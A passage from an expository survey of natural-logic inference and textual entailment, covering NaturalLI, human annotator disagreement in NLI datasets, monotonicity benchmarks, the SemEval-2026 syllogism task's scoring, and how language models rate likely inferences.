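Another approach keeps the steps of natural logic but lets a program take some invalid steps, with a penalty. Angeli and Manning (2014) built such a program, NaturalLI, to decide whether common-sense statements, such as "cats have tails", are true. MacCartney and Manning's NatLog compared one premise with one hypothesis, whereas NaturalLI had to find a useful premise in a database of 270 million facts in ordinary language.

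It searches backwards from the statement in question, changing a word or phrase at a time until it arrives at a known fact. Asked whether no carnivores eat animals, it can take this path:

1. No carnivores eat animals. (the question)
2. The carnivores eat animals.
3. The cat eats animals.
4. The cat ate an animal.
5. The cat ate a mouse. (in the database)

Read from the bottom up, this is a proof by edits in MacCartney and Manning's style. The last edit replaces "the" with "no", which NaturalLI treats as negation, so the known fact contradicts the statement and the answer is "false". Some steps are not strictly valid, since a cat that once ate an animal may not eat animals habitually.

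During the search NaturalLI doesn't need to remember which of the seven relations holds so far. Angeli and Manning noticed that three states are enough: the starting fact entails the current sentence, contradicts it, or leaves it unknown. The next edit still has one of the seven relations, after projection, and determines the new state:

| Relation of the next edit | If entailed so far | If contradicted so far |
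|---|---|---|
| equivalence | entailed | contradicted |
| forward entailment | entailed | unknown |
| reverse entailment | unknown | contradicted |
| negation | contradicted | entailed |
| alternation | contradicted | unknown |
| cover | unknown | entailed |
| independence | unknown | unknown |

In the proof that Stimpy the cat is not a poodle, the label changes from "entailed" to "contradicted" when "dog" replaces "cat", then returns to "entailed" when "not" is added and stays there. Once a proof's label becomes "unknown", no later edit can change it. Two labels alone usually don't give enough information to chain inferences, but here the program keeps the exact relation for each new edit.

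The costs are the approximate part of NaturalLI. It multiplies the size of each step by a learned cost, which depends on the type of step, whether the current state is "entailed" or "contradicted", and whether the word is in an upward or a downward position. When a step follows WordNet from a word to a more general one, its size depends on how much more common the general concept is in text. The step from "cat" to "feline" has a size of only 0.37, so the program can get from "cat" to "animal" through six intermediate words at a lower cost than six full steps.

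Other steps are not valid even in principle. NaturalLI can replace a word with any of the 100 words whose neural network representations are most similar to its own, and it treats the two words as equivalent. "Cat" and "dog" count as close neighbors. Angeli and Manning acknowledge that such words are not equivalent and rely on a penalty for each replacement to limit the resulting errors. They also approximate projection, using one simplified table for all quantifiers. The table treats "some cats like milk" and "some cats hate milk" as excluding each other, which is wrong because the sentences may be about different cats. A step that would lead to "unknown" can also leave the state unchanged, with a penalty that may be high enough to rule the step out.

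Angeli and Manning report that 91% of the common-sense statements their program accepted were true (precision), and that it accepted 49% of the true ones (recall). They also report that it captures strict natural-logic inferences on FraCaS.

These figures show that low-cost, slightly unsound steps can be useful on average, but such steps cannot guarantee that any single chain is correct. Summing costs along a path resembles Adams's sum of uncertainties, except that a learned cost reflects how a type of step usually turns out. Suppose the database contains "Birds fly" and the program reads it as a statement about all birds. The step to "Robins fly" is then of the same type as the step to "Penguins fly". Their costs can differ with how often people write about each bird, which is unrelated to whether it can fly.

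NaturalLI is now mainly of historical interest. When Hu and colleagues introduced MonaLog in 2019, they described logic-based systems as far outpaced by models trained on data. Those models learn from labeled pairs and need no separate penalty for an unsound step. If annotators gave valid and likely inferences the same label, the models learn them as one relation.

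## Disagreement among human judges

Comparing natural logic's inferences with readers' judgments assumes that readers mostly draw the same conclusions. If readers split evenly over whether a text entails a hypothesis, any answer from natural logic will differ from the judgments of at least half of them. There is also no "typical reader" in that case, which the definition of textual entailment requires.

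Datasets usually publish only a majority vote or an average for each sentence pair, which hides disagreement among the judges. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked at the individual judgements and found that disagreement often persists as more people judge the same pair.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets. These included SNLI, the five-grade collection by Zhang and colleagues, and MNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other kinds of text. Fifty paid online workers rated each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After discarding unreliable workers and a few unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

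If each pair has one true answer and people merely make slips, the ratings should form a single bell-shaped curve around that answer, whereas two ways of understanding the pair should produce two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single hump, but in 20% of pairs a second curve in the mixture carried more than a fifth of the total weight. The mixtures rarely predicted the held-back ratings worse than the single curve did, so the second curve is unlikely to be an accident of which ratings were used for fitting.

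Some of these splits concern facts that natural logic needs in its word list. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something is always forceful, and about whether "confess that" commits the speaker to the truth of what follows. Whoever compiles the list has to choose one answer even when competent speakers disagree.

### Does more information settle it?

Perhaps people disagree because single sentences leave too much out, and each reader fills the gaps differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by replacing one word with a related one, the kind of step natural logic handles best. They took 300 word pairs (a word and a more general one, two opposites, or two words of the same kind) and made the replacements in sentences from Wikipedia. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw a whole paragraph as the premise.

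Raters disagreed more when given more context, with the variance of their ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction while a smaller group stayed neutral. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could itself increase the variance. But tiredness should only spread the ratings out rather than split them into groups, and the evidence for separate groups was stronger with sentences than with words, though it did not increase significantly from sentences to paragraphs.

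For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had the same five people judge the hypotheses of 225 SNLI pairs twice, first against the premise, which is a photograph's caption, and then against the photograph itself. All the pairs had originally been labelled neutral, so the photograph could have settled many questions that the caption left open. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs but rose for 85, with no clear change on average. A photograph answers some questions but also gives people more to interpret.

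When the judges split three to two, their average confidence was about 4.7 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous, so they were not merely guessing on the divided items. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair given by one person for the caption and the photograph, and in 157 of them the label stayed the same while the reason changed. Agreement on a label is therefore weaker evidence of a shared interpretation than it seems.

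### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, deliberately contains difficult items, because they chose only pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. (ChaosNLI also has a third part, which uses a different task.)

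With so many labels, carelessness could easily be mistaken for disagreement. Workers first had to label five easy items correctly, and about 40% failed. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check on which more than 95% of earlier judges had agreed. Workers who did badly on these checks could not continue. This screening may also have removed a few careful workers with unusual standards.

Here are four items from ChaosNLI, with three of the premises shortened:

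| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols | 94 | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 7 | 93 | 0 | 0.37 |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
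| Tourist Information offices can be very helpful | Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful | 25 | 49 | 26 | 1.51 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly the labels are spread. It is the sum, over the three labels, of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the share of judges who chose that label. For the tourist offices, this gives

0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.49 × log₂(1/0.49) + 0.26 × log₂(1/0.26) = 0.500 + 0.504 + 0.505 ≈ 1.51 bits.

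Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and peaks at about 1.58 bits when each label gets a third of the votes. The people who chose entailment for the tourist offices may have taken "can be" as a hint that not all the offices are helpful, while those who chose contradiction may have read the premise as general praise.

On the strict definition, all four hypotheses are neutral. Almost all the judges of the first item gave the same label, which differed from natural logic's. The judges of the second were nearly as unanimous, but their label matched natural logic's. Yet both hypotheses are likely rather than certain, and the instructions for both asked whether the statement was "definitely correct". So even on these selected items, judges often agree on one answer, which may differ from natural logic's, but it is hard to predict from the instructions which likely inferences people will accept.

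Items like the last two are also less common in ordinary data. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of these pairs was less than half that of the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

### Mistakes and real differences

When annotators disagree about an item, some of their labels may be plain errors and others defensible readings. To separate the two, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and explain each label in one sentence. Annotators could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, the same four annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their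 own explanation for it.

In one example, the premise is that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered neutral because a minimum price gives no information about the maximum. One chose entailment and another contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons. Neutral is therefore the only valid label, and it is also the strict answer.

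Of the 500 items, 188 contained at least one such error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

The definition can misclassify both real variation and error. Annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, and some may have given up a defensible reading because another one persuaded them. In the preprint example, two of the other annotators still accepted the case for contradiction. Someone who reliably commits a logical fallacy will also approve of it again a month later, and it will count as real variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore measure whether people stand by their judgements, not whether the judgements are valid.

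Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, asked how much of the disagreement in this dataset comes from the items and how much from the annotators. The annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own labels, while the item made almost no difference. When they judged each other's explanations, both the item and the annotator mattered, and some pairs of annotators regularly understood each other better than others did. Chew and colleagues conclude that several consistent ways of judging describe these data better than one truth with random errors around it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also finds that the annotators use the three labels at different rates. These findings come from only four annotators, at least three of whom were students or researchers in computational linguistics.

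### Negation, quantifiers and downward positions

If disagreement among judges came from logic, it should be most common in examples with words such as "not", "every" and "most". People often check a hypothesis by asking whether it describes the same situation in more general terms. This shortcut works in upward positions but gives the wrong answer in downward ones, so judges who use it should disagree there with judges who follow the logic.

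Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. A program searched each hypothesis for words that create downward or non-monotone positions. It found none in 2,558 hypotheses, which it tagged as upward, and at least one in the other 555.

Entropy was somewhat higher in the second group. Choi reports the difference as Cliff's δ, the probability that a random upward item has higher entropy than a random item from the second group, minus the probability that it has lower entropy. The value was -0.284, so the upward item has the lower entropy in about 64% of such pairs, counting ties as half.

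Even this modest figure probably overstates the effect. SNLI hypotheses are mostly upward and cause less disagreement overall, so combining the two datasets makes upward sentences appear to cause less disagreement than they do. Within MNLI alone, the difference between upward and downward hypotheses shrinks to -0.110. The tagging is also imperfect. When Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand, about one in nine of those tagged as not upward contained no relevant word. The program had counted, for example, the "little" in "little children". Random errors would hide part of a real effect, but errors concentrated on the wrong items could reduce it to almost nothing.

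Logical words barely help predict how much judges will disagree about an individual item. The four tagging classes (upward, downward, non-monotone and mixed) explain between 3% and 4% of the variation in entropy, and a model using twenty features of the premise and hypothesis explains 5%. Given one item from the more disputed half of the data and one from the less disputed half, such features can be used to pick out the more disputed item about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

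Chew and colleagues found a similarly weak effect in VariErr. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about 22% higher when only one of the two sentences contained a negation. The effect disappeared when they controlled for whether the item was ambiguous, but they had inferred ambiguity from the labels themselves, so one can learn little from this about what makes an item ambiguous.

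Logical words might still change what people disagree about. Researchers have sorted the possible reasons in two ways. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, classify linguistic properties of the items. LiTEx, a later scheme by Hong and colleagues, sorts annotators' explanations into eight types, such as conflicts of logical structure, pragmatic inference (what the speaker seems to mean) and factual knowledge. Choi compared the explanations for 498 items that appear in both ChaosNLI and VariErr:

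| Items with at least one ... | Upward hypotheses | Other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| label that counts as an error (items with several labels only) | 33% | 40% |
| explanation about logical structure | 21% | 23% |
| explanation about pragmatics or world knowledge | 53% | 49% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. People gave logical reasons about as often for sentences with downward or non-monotone words as for sentences without them.

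### What selecting the disputed items changed

These results describe pairs that were already in dispute. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, repeated the comparison on the full development sets of SNLI and MNLI, about 30,000 items, using each item's five original labels. This time the outcome was how many of the five labels formed a majority (none, three, four or five).

In all seven comparisons, annotators agreed slightly more on hypotheses with downward or non-monotone words, reversing the direction of the earlier result. In the main MNLI set, these hypotheses made up 35% of the unanimous items but 31% of those with a three-to-two majority. The effects were tiny, with δ between 0.03 and 0.06, and the SNLI result could easily be due to chance. Their sizes are not directly comparable with the earlier -0.284, because five labels measure agreement much more coarsely than a hundred,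 but a coarser measure normally weakens an effect without reversing it.

So the extra disagreement seems to be specific to the selected items and not to these words in general. Choi does not establish why. One possibility is that many hypotheses with a negation are easy to label, such as "The man is not asleep" for the premise "A man is asleep". People label these unanimously, so they never enter ChaosNLI, which leaves only the harder negations.

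### Do the judges follow the rules?

Choi offers two explanations for the near absence of an effect but cannot decide between them. People may handle negation and quantifiers so well that these words cause no extra trouble. Or they may picture the scene and judge whether the hypothesis fits it, without applying the rules at all. In that case, sentences with "every" would be hard for the same reasons as sentences without it.

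The level of disagreement alone cannot show whether labels are correct, because people can agree on a wrong answer. Most people given the premises of *fesapo* accepted the same invalid conclusion. If everyone used the same faulty shortcut in downward positions, entropy would be low even though every label was wrong.

Heit and Rotello's experiment on categories offers better evidence, since the step from "all birds" to "all robins" is in a downward position. Students asked about validity usually accepted this step and rejected its reverse. People can evidently follow the direction of "all" in short, artificial sentences, though they do so less strictly when the question is looser. The experiment doesn't show whether they do the same with a sentence from a telephone conversation.

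A less interesting explanation is that many of the 555 items may not depend on the logical word they contain. Choi's program classifies a whole sentence by the words in it, while the monotonicity calculus marks positions within the sentence. A hypothesis with "every" therefore counts as downward even if it differs from the premise only in the predicate, where "every" is upward. Another downward item, "I discovered what nothing was when I moved out there", hardly tests whether people understand "nothing". "There is a lack of experienced pilots" counts as upward, although "lack" works much like a negation. A proper test would use pairs that differ only in monotonicity, such as "No dogs bark" followed by either "No puppies bark" or "No animals bark", and would record how often people are right as well as how often they agree.

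### Is a majority label a fair standard?

A majority among five people is an unreliable measurement. Suppose 60% of all readers would choose entailment and 40% neutral. Five readers picked at random will return a majority for neutral about 32% of the time. Nie and colleagues found similar rates when they collected 100 labels per item, with the majority changing for 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. One of the changed items was the one about the woman with headphones, originally labeled entailment by three votes to two. Because the selected items are a small part of each dataset, these changes affect only about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the full MNLI development set.

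More votes would fix the instability but not the loss of information, since a split of 51 to 49 still gets the same label as a unanimous vote. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, like Nie and colleagues, therefore want datasets to keep the whole distribution of judgements and to score models against it. Designers of programs that use entailment judgements could then choose how to handle disputed inferences. There is also little point in rewarding a model for predicting which side won a close vote. The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 got about 90% of the labels right where people agreed most, and only about half where people agreed least.

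Raw distributions also have problems, the first being the errors that VariErr exposed. Sometimes nearly all the disagreement is error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences such as "She began the book", where the listener has to supply an activity. Most people think of reading, but she might be writing it. Typically only one label was correct for inferences of this type, but judges disagreed because some had difficulty imagining another scenario. Training a model on the full spread of answers would teach it to reproduce their errors.

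A distribution of judgments can also be misread as a probability. Seven of the hundred judges chose entailment for the woman with headphones, but this does not mean that there is a 7% chance that she is listening to music. Most of the others probably thought it quite likely but answered neutral because it was not certain. The same 50–50 split could come from an ambiguous sentence, from two standards of certainty, or from two groups with different background knowledge. Korman and colleagues' definition handles the last case by specifying the group of readers, but a distribution collected from an unspecified mixture of people does not separate the groups.

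Chew and colleagues suggest choosing the standard based on the source of the disagreement. If some items are hard for everyone and the annotators otherwise behave alike, a single label is defensible. If the disagreement depends on who is annotating, it is better to keep the annotators' judgements separate.

That advice suits textual entailment, which is defined by what a typical reader would infer. A large majority is reasonable evidence of that, and where there is no large majority, the split is the more accurate answer. Validity, however, does not depend on human judgements. For *fesapo*, both the majority label and the full distribution would count against a conclusion that can be proved in four short steps. A dataset meant to test valid inference therefore has to take its labels from the logic and use human judgements only to check that people read the sentences as intended.

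## Testing language models on validity and on likelihood

Suppose a model has to classify 100 pairs of sentences by whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In 50 pairs the inference is valid, in 20 it is likely but not valid, and in 30 it is neither. An answer key based on validity marks 50 pairs as entailments. One based on readers' judgments marks 70, assuming that readers accept both the valid and the likely inferences.

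| Model | Score on the validity key | Score on the reader's key |
|---|---|---|
| accepts exactly the valid inferences | 100 | 80 |
| accepts the valid and the likely inferences | 80 | 100 |
| aims at validity but misses 20 valid inferences | 80 | 60 |
| accepts everything | 50 | 70 |

The first two models make no mistakes by their own standards, but each loses 20 points on the other's key. The second and third models have the same score on the validity key, but the second loses points because it judges likelihood, and the third because it is bad at logic. Scoring them on the likelihood key, or scoring the three types of pair separately, would distinguish them.

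### Early tests of monotonicity

In 2019, Hitomi Yanaka and colleagues published two datasets on the substitutions of the monotonicity calculus, a test set called MED and a larger, automatically generated training set called HELP. The best NLI models of the time got fewer than 55% of the MED items right and did especially badly in downward positions. Extra training on HELP improved the results, but models trained on substitutions in one direction did not reliably handle substitutions in the other.

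These errors had little to do with whether the standard was validity or likelihood. "No dogs bark" makes "No animals bark" neither certain nor likely, so a model that accepts the inference is wrong by both standards.

Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts followed in 2020 with MoNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. Some of the pairs contain a negation. Models trained on general NLI data failed systematically on the negated pairs, as they would if they compared the two words and ignored the "not". Some training on MoNLI itself fixed this.

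Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the improved network followed the rule internally. The rule has two steps: find the relation between the two words, then reverse it if there is a negation. They copied the network's internal activity at one point from its processing of one pair into its processing of another, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if that activity encoded the word relation. It did on some subsets of MoNLI, so they concluded that the network had at least partly learned the rule.

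Syllogisms test a closely related skill, since every valid form relies on the monotonicity rule. They also make it easy to vary how believable an argument is without changing its logic.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones. This is the *content effect*, which psychologists have long studied in syllogisms. SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language technology, held a competition on the effect in 2026. Teams had to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of how plausible it sounds.

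The training data consisted of 960 English syllogisms. According to Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 240 were valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, illustrate the four groups with simple arguments:

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
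|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cats are animals; Luna is a cat; so Luna is an animal | All birds can swim; eagles are birds; so eagles can swim |
| Invalid | All dogs have fur; some pets have fur; so some pets are dogs | All rocks are soft; all clouds are soft; so rocks are clouds |

The competition had four parts. The first used English syllogisms, and the second added irrelevant premises that systems had to identify. The third and fourth repeated these tasks in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, although all the training data was in English.

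In one of the organizers' examples, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it. Accepting this argument is a mistake by the reader's standard too, because textual entailment requires the reader to infer the hypothesis from the text, not just already believe it. A content effect is therefore different from a preference for likely inference over valid inference.

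### How the score works

The organizers measured the content effect by comparing accuracy across the four groups. Write A for the accuracy on a group, with V for valid, I for invalid, B for believable and U for unbelievable. The content effect CE is the average of four differences, in percentage points:

CE = ( |A(VB) − A(IB)| + |A(VU) − A(IU)| + |A(VB) − A(VU)| + |A(IB) − A(IU)| ) / 4

The combined score then reduces the overall accuracy according to the size of this effect:

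score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the real-world terms. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. The score is the accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + 2.15), which is 96.34 / 2.147, or 44.86. A perfect system would score 100.

Even a single error can lower the score sharply. Li and colleagues also report a stronger commercial model with 99.48% accuracy, or one mistake in the 191 test items. If the mistake falls in a group of 47, that group's accuracy drops by 2.13 points. The group appears in two of the four differences, so the content effect is 1.06 and the score falls from 100 to 57.68. A single mistake has to fall in some group whatever its cause, so it is not evidence that believability influenced the model.

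Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect chance alone produces. For a model that is equally accurate on all four groups, with accuracy a (as a fraction) and N items in each group, the expected value is approximately

200 × √( a(1 − a) / (πN) ).

With 48 items per group and 98% accuracy, this gives 2.3. At the 96.34% accuracy of the model in the worked case, it gives about 3.1, more than the 2.15 that Li and colleagues measured. Their result is therefore no evidence of a content effect, although the scoring formula counts it as one. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to the first part of the competition had a content effect too large to explain by chance.

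The content effect score can also reflect a system's preference for one answer, regardless of believability. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a system in which a language model extracts the structure of the argument and the logic program Z3 checks it. Used alone, the system correctly judged 50.5% of the valid believable arguments, 53.9% of the valid unbelievable ones, and 97% to 98% of the invalid ones. Believability made little difference to accuracy, but the content effect was 26.28, mostly because of the first two terms of the formula, which measure a preference for one answer over the other. Separate accuracies for the four groups, with their margins of error, would be more informative than the combined score.

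### Why looking up the form works

Several systems nevertheless scored exactly 100 on the English syllogisms. One way to do this is to identify each syllogism's form and check whether it is on a list of valid forms. Each of the three sentences has one of Aristotle's four types, and the shared term can occupy four combinations of positions in the premises, so there are only 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms, of which 24 are valid on Aristotle's assumptions. Once a program has correctly identified the form, it no longer uses the syllogism's words, so believability can't affect the answer.

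*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) built such a system and scored 100. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." and then applied fixed rules. This method also scored 100 in English, and in the twelve languages once the model had translated the logical words into English. When the same model judged the English arguments directly, it was still 98.43% accurate. Some of its few errors involved believable conclusions that did not follow, and others involved phrases such as "a number of".

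The hardest step for these systems is interpreting the sentences correctly. For example, Akinfaderin and Diallo's system treated "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, as an ordinary "no" statement. Such mistakes mostly make valid arguments look invalid, because only 24 of the 256 syllogistic forms are valid and a misinterpreted valid form rarely matches another valid form. Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used the logic program only to settle close votes among five language-model judges. It changed 30 of the 960 answers. Of these changes, 19 were right, and the other 11 wrongly rejected valid arguments.

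Shaikh and colleagues reached 100 without a lookup table by training a much smaller language model on about 23,500 syllogisms, many of which they generated from the 256 forms with real nouns, random nouns and invented symbols. The model got every English test item right, even without the special training methods they had designed to suppress the content effect. They also report perfect scores on English arguments with irrelevant premises and on plain arguments in twelve languages, but 89% accuracy when the two complications were combined. The model saw so many examples of every form that it may have learned something equivalent to the table. Its score is therefore good evidence that it can recognize syllogisms, but much weaker evidence about how it handles other kinds of argument. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking in Schemas* that ordinary language models show a much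 smaller content effect, with no loss of accuracy, when they reason through explicit argument schemas.

The answer key depends on how people read English. Kartáč and colleagues checked 21 disagreements between their system and the labels in the first 500 training items, and attributed ten of them to wrong labels. For example, the organizers had marked as invalid the argument that all animals are flightless, every bird is an animal, and so there are no birds that are not flightless. This type of error did not appear in the test set. Other disagreements came from sentences such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant". The organizers read this as "no flower is a plant", while the system treated it as "not every flower is a plant".

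### Two keys for the same syllogisms

Whether a syllogism counts as valid also depends on the convention used. Of the 24 forms on the traditional list, 15 are valid without further assumptions, and the other nine are valid only if certain terms apply to at least one thing. The competition's labels follow the traditional convention, which counts all 24 as valid. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scored models under both conventions, which is a real instance of the two-key example.

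They combined the 24 forms with 200 sets of terms in both English and Chinese, producing 9,600 arguments. In half of them, the subject of the conclusion was something that does not exist, such as unicorns. Under the traditional answer key, every argument is valid. Under the modern key, arguments in the 15 undisputed forms are valid and those in the nine disputed forms are invalid.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 62.5% (15/24) on the traditional key and 100% on the modern one. It accepted every argument in the 15 undisputed forms and rejected every argument in the 9 disputed ones. Someone who saw only the traditional score might conclude that GPT-5 is poor at syllogisms.

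For any model, the two scores together reveal how it treated each set of forms. Let a be the share of arguments in the undisputed forms that it accepts, and b the share in the disputed forms. Then

- traditional score = 62.5a + 37.5b
- modern score = 62.5a + 37.5(1 − b)

Solving these equations gives the last two columns of the following table, which covers the English arguments.

| Model | Subject exists? | Traditional | Modern | Undisputed accepted | Disputed accepted |
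|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 62.5 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 63.5 | 99.0 | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 98.4 | 64.0 | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 85.5 | 69.6 | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | yes | 64.8 | 97.7 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 50.3 | 56.9 | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 100 | 62.5 | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3 8B rejected nearly half of the arguments that are valid on either convention, so the choice of convention doesn't fully explain its errors. Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly all of these arguments. Its answers varied only on the disputed forms, where it accepted conclusions about things that don't exist and rejected conclusions about things that do. One would expect the opposite if facts about the world influenced its answers. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when there are no instances to think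 about. Another possibility is that the model treats premises about unicorns as a story in which unicorns exist.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has a perfect traditional score because it answered "valid" every time. The dataset contains no argument that is invalid under both conventions, so it can't distinguish a model that follows Aristotle from one that accepts everything. Zang and colleagues interpret larger models' shift from traditional to modern answers as an evolution towards more rigorous logic. That seems too generous to the modern convention, since both are exact once stated. Their more useful finding is that training a model to reason at length can change which convention it follows, as the two versions of Qwen3-8B illustrate.

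GPT-5 rejects *Fesapo*, the syllogism about cats, penguins and birds, and most people miss it, but probably for different reasons. *Fesapo* is one of the nine disputed forms, and GPT-5 rejects exactly the forms that need the extra assumption. Most people instead drew a conclusion that is invalid under either convention.

### Rating how likely something is

Tests of likely inference have no answer key in this sense, so researchers compare models with people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues built the ProbCOPA dataset for this purpose in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026). They took 105 items from an older test, in which a person reads about an event and picks the more plausible of two results. They then split each item into two inferences, one for each result. For example, "A drought occurred in the region" is the premise for both "The crops perished" and "The water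 became contaminated". Almost none of the 210 inferences is valid, but they range from very unlikely to nearly certain.

Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference on a scale from 0 to 100. Kamath and colleagues had new participants rate 30 of the inferences, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. They then gave the same inferences and instructions to eight models that write out reasoning before answering, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30 ratings per inference from each model.

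Models and people mostly agreed on the items that people considered very likely or very unlikely. On the items in between, the models tended to choose one side and rarely gave ratings near the middle, although GPT-5 gave middle ratings somewhat more often than the others. Allowing the models more reasoning did not significantly change their median rating on any of the 30 items that Kamath and colleagues checked.

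The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. With Gemini 3, this was true of every item. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, produced gibberish before it produced as much variety as people show. Asking models to adopt different personas had little effect. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but the ratings of a second group of people were closer still.

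This second result is harder to interpret than the first. Thirty answers from one model are more like thirty answers from one person than one answer each from thirty people, so the low variation is a fault only if the model is meant to stand in for a population. Avoiding middle values is a more serious problem, because a user who asks how likely something is needs to know when the chances are about even.

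However, a rating of 50 would not always accurately summarize what people think. Kamath and colleagues found no item on which people closely agreed that the hypothesis was moderately likely. When the median was near the middle, individual ratings varied widely and people tended to take longer to answer.

The ratings for each item seemed to have a single peak, unlike the split judgments that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in a fifth of their NLI pairs. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that better-chosen items avoid sharp differences in interpretation. That may be right, but with fewer than 30 ratings, a small second group could easily go undetected.

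They also read 100 of the models' reasoning chains and found that 90 included alternative outcomes. Given a flat bicycle tire and the hypothesis that the owner pumped it up, a model might list replacing the tube or going to a repair shop as alternatives. But including these alternatives did not lead to moderate ratings.

### Reasoning chains and divided labels

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied what this reasoning contributes. They used ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. For each item, they compared the probability a model gave to each label, before and after reasoning, with the spread of human labels.

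Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human distribution in nearly every case. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the majority label, improved for all seven models on the SNLI items but fell for five of them on the more varied MNLI items, in one case from 68.8% to 64.4%.

To find out whether the text of the reasoning or the model reading it was responsible, Chen and colleagues gave each model the chains that other models had written. They then calculated how much of the variation in the results depended on the source of the chain and how much on the model that finished the task. The figures for MNLI were:

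| Result | Due to the chain | Due to the model reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Distance from the human distribution | 8.7% | 83.3% |

The chain therefore determines which label gets the highest probability, while the model's own tendencies mostly determine how the rest is divided. The first finding is less surprising than the figure suggests, because chains usually end by stating an answer, and a model that reads "so the answer is neutral" will probably repeat it. When Chen and colleagues cut off the last tenth of each chain, the share of the variation in accuracy explained by the chain fell to 65%, and when they cut off the last fifth, it fell to 38%.

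The drop on MNLI could mean that reasoning made the models worse at understanding the sentences, or that it made them stricter, so that they changed "entailment" to "neutral" for inferences that most people accept. Being stricter in this way would not be a failure of deduction. Counting how often each label changed to each of the others would help to decide between these explanations.

### "Entailment by democracy"

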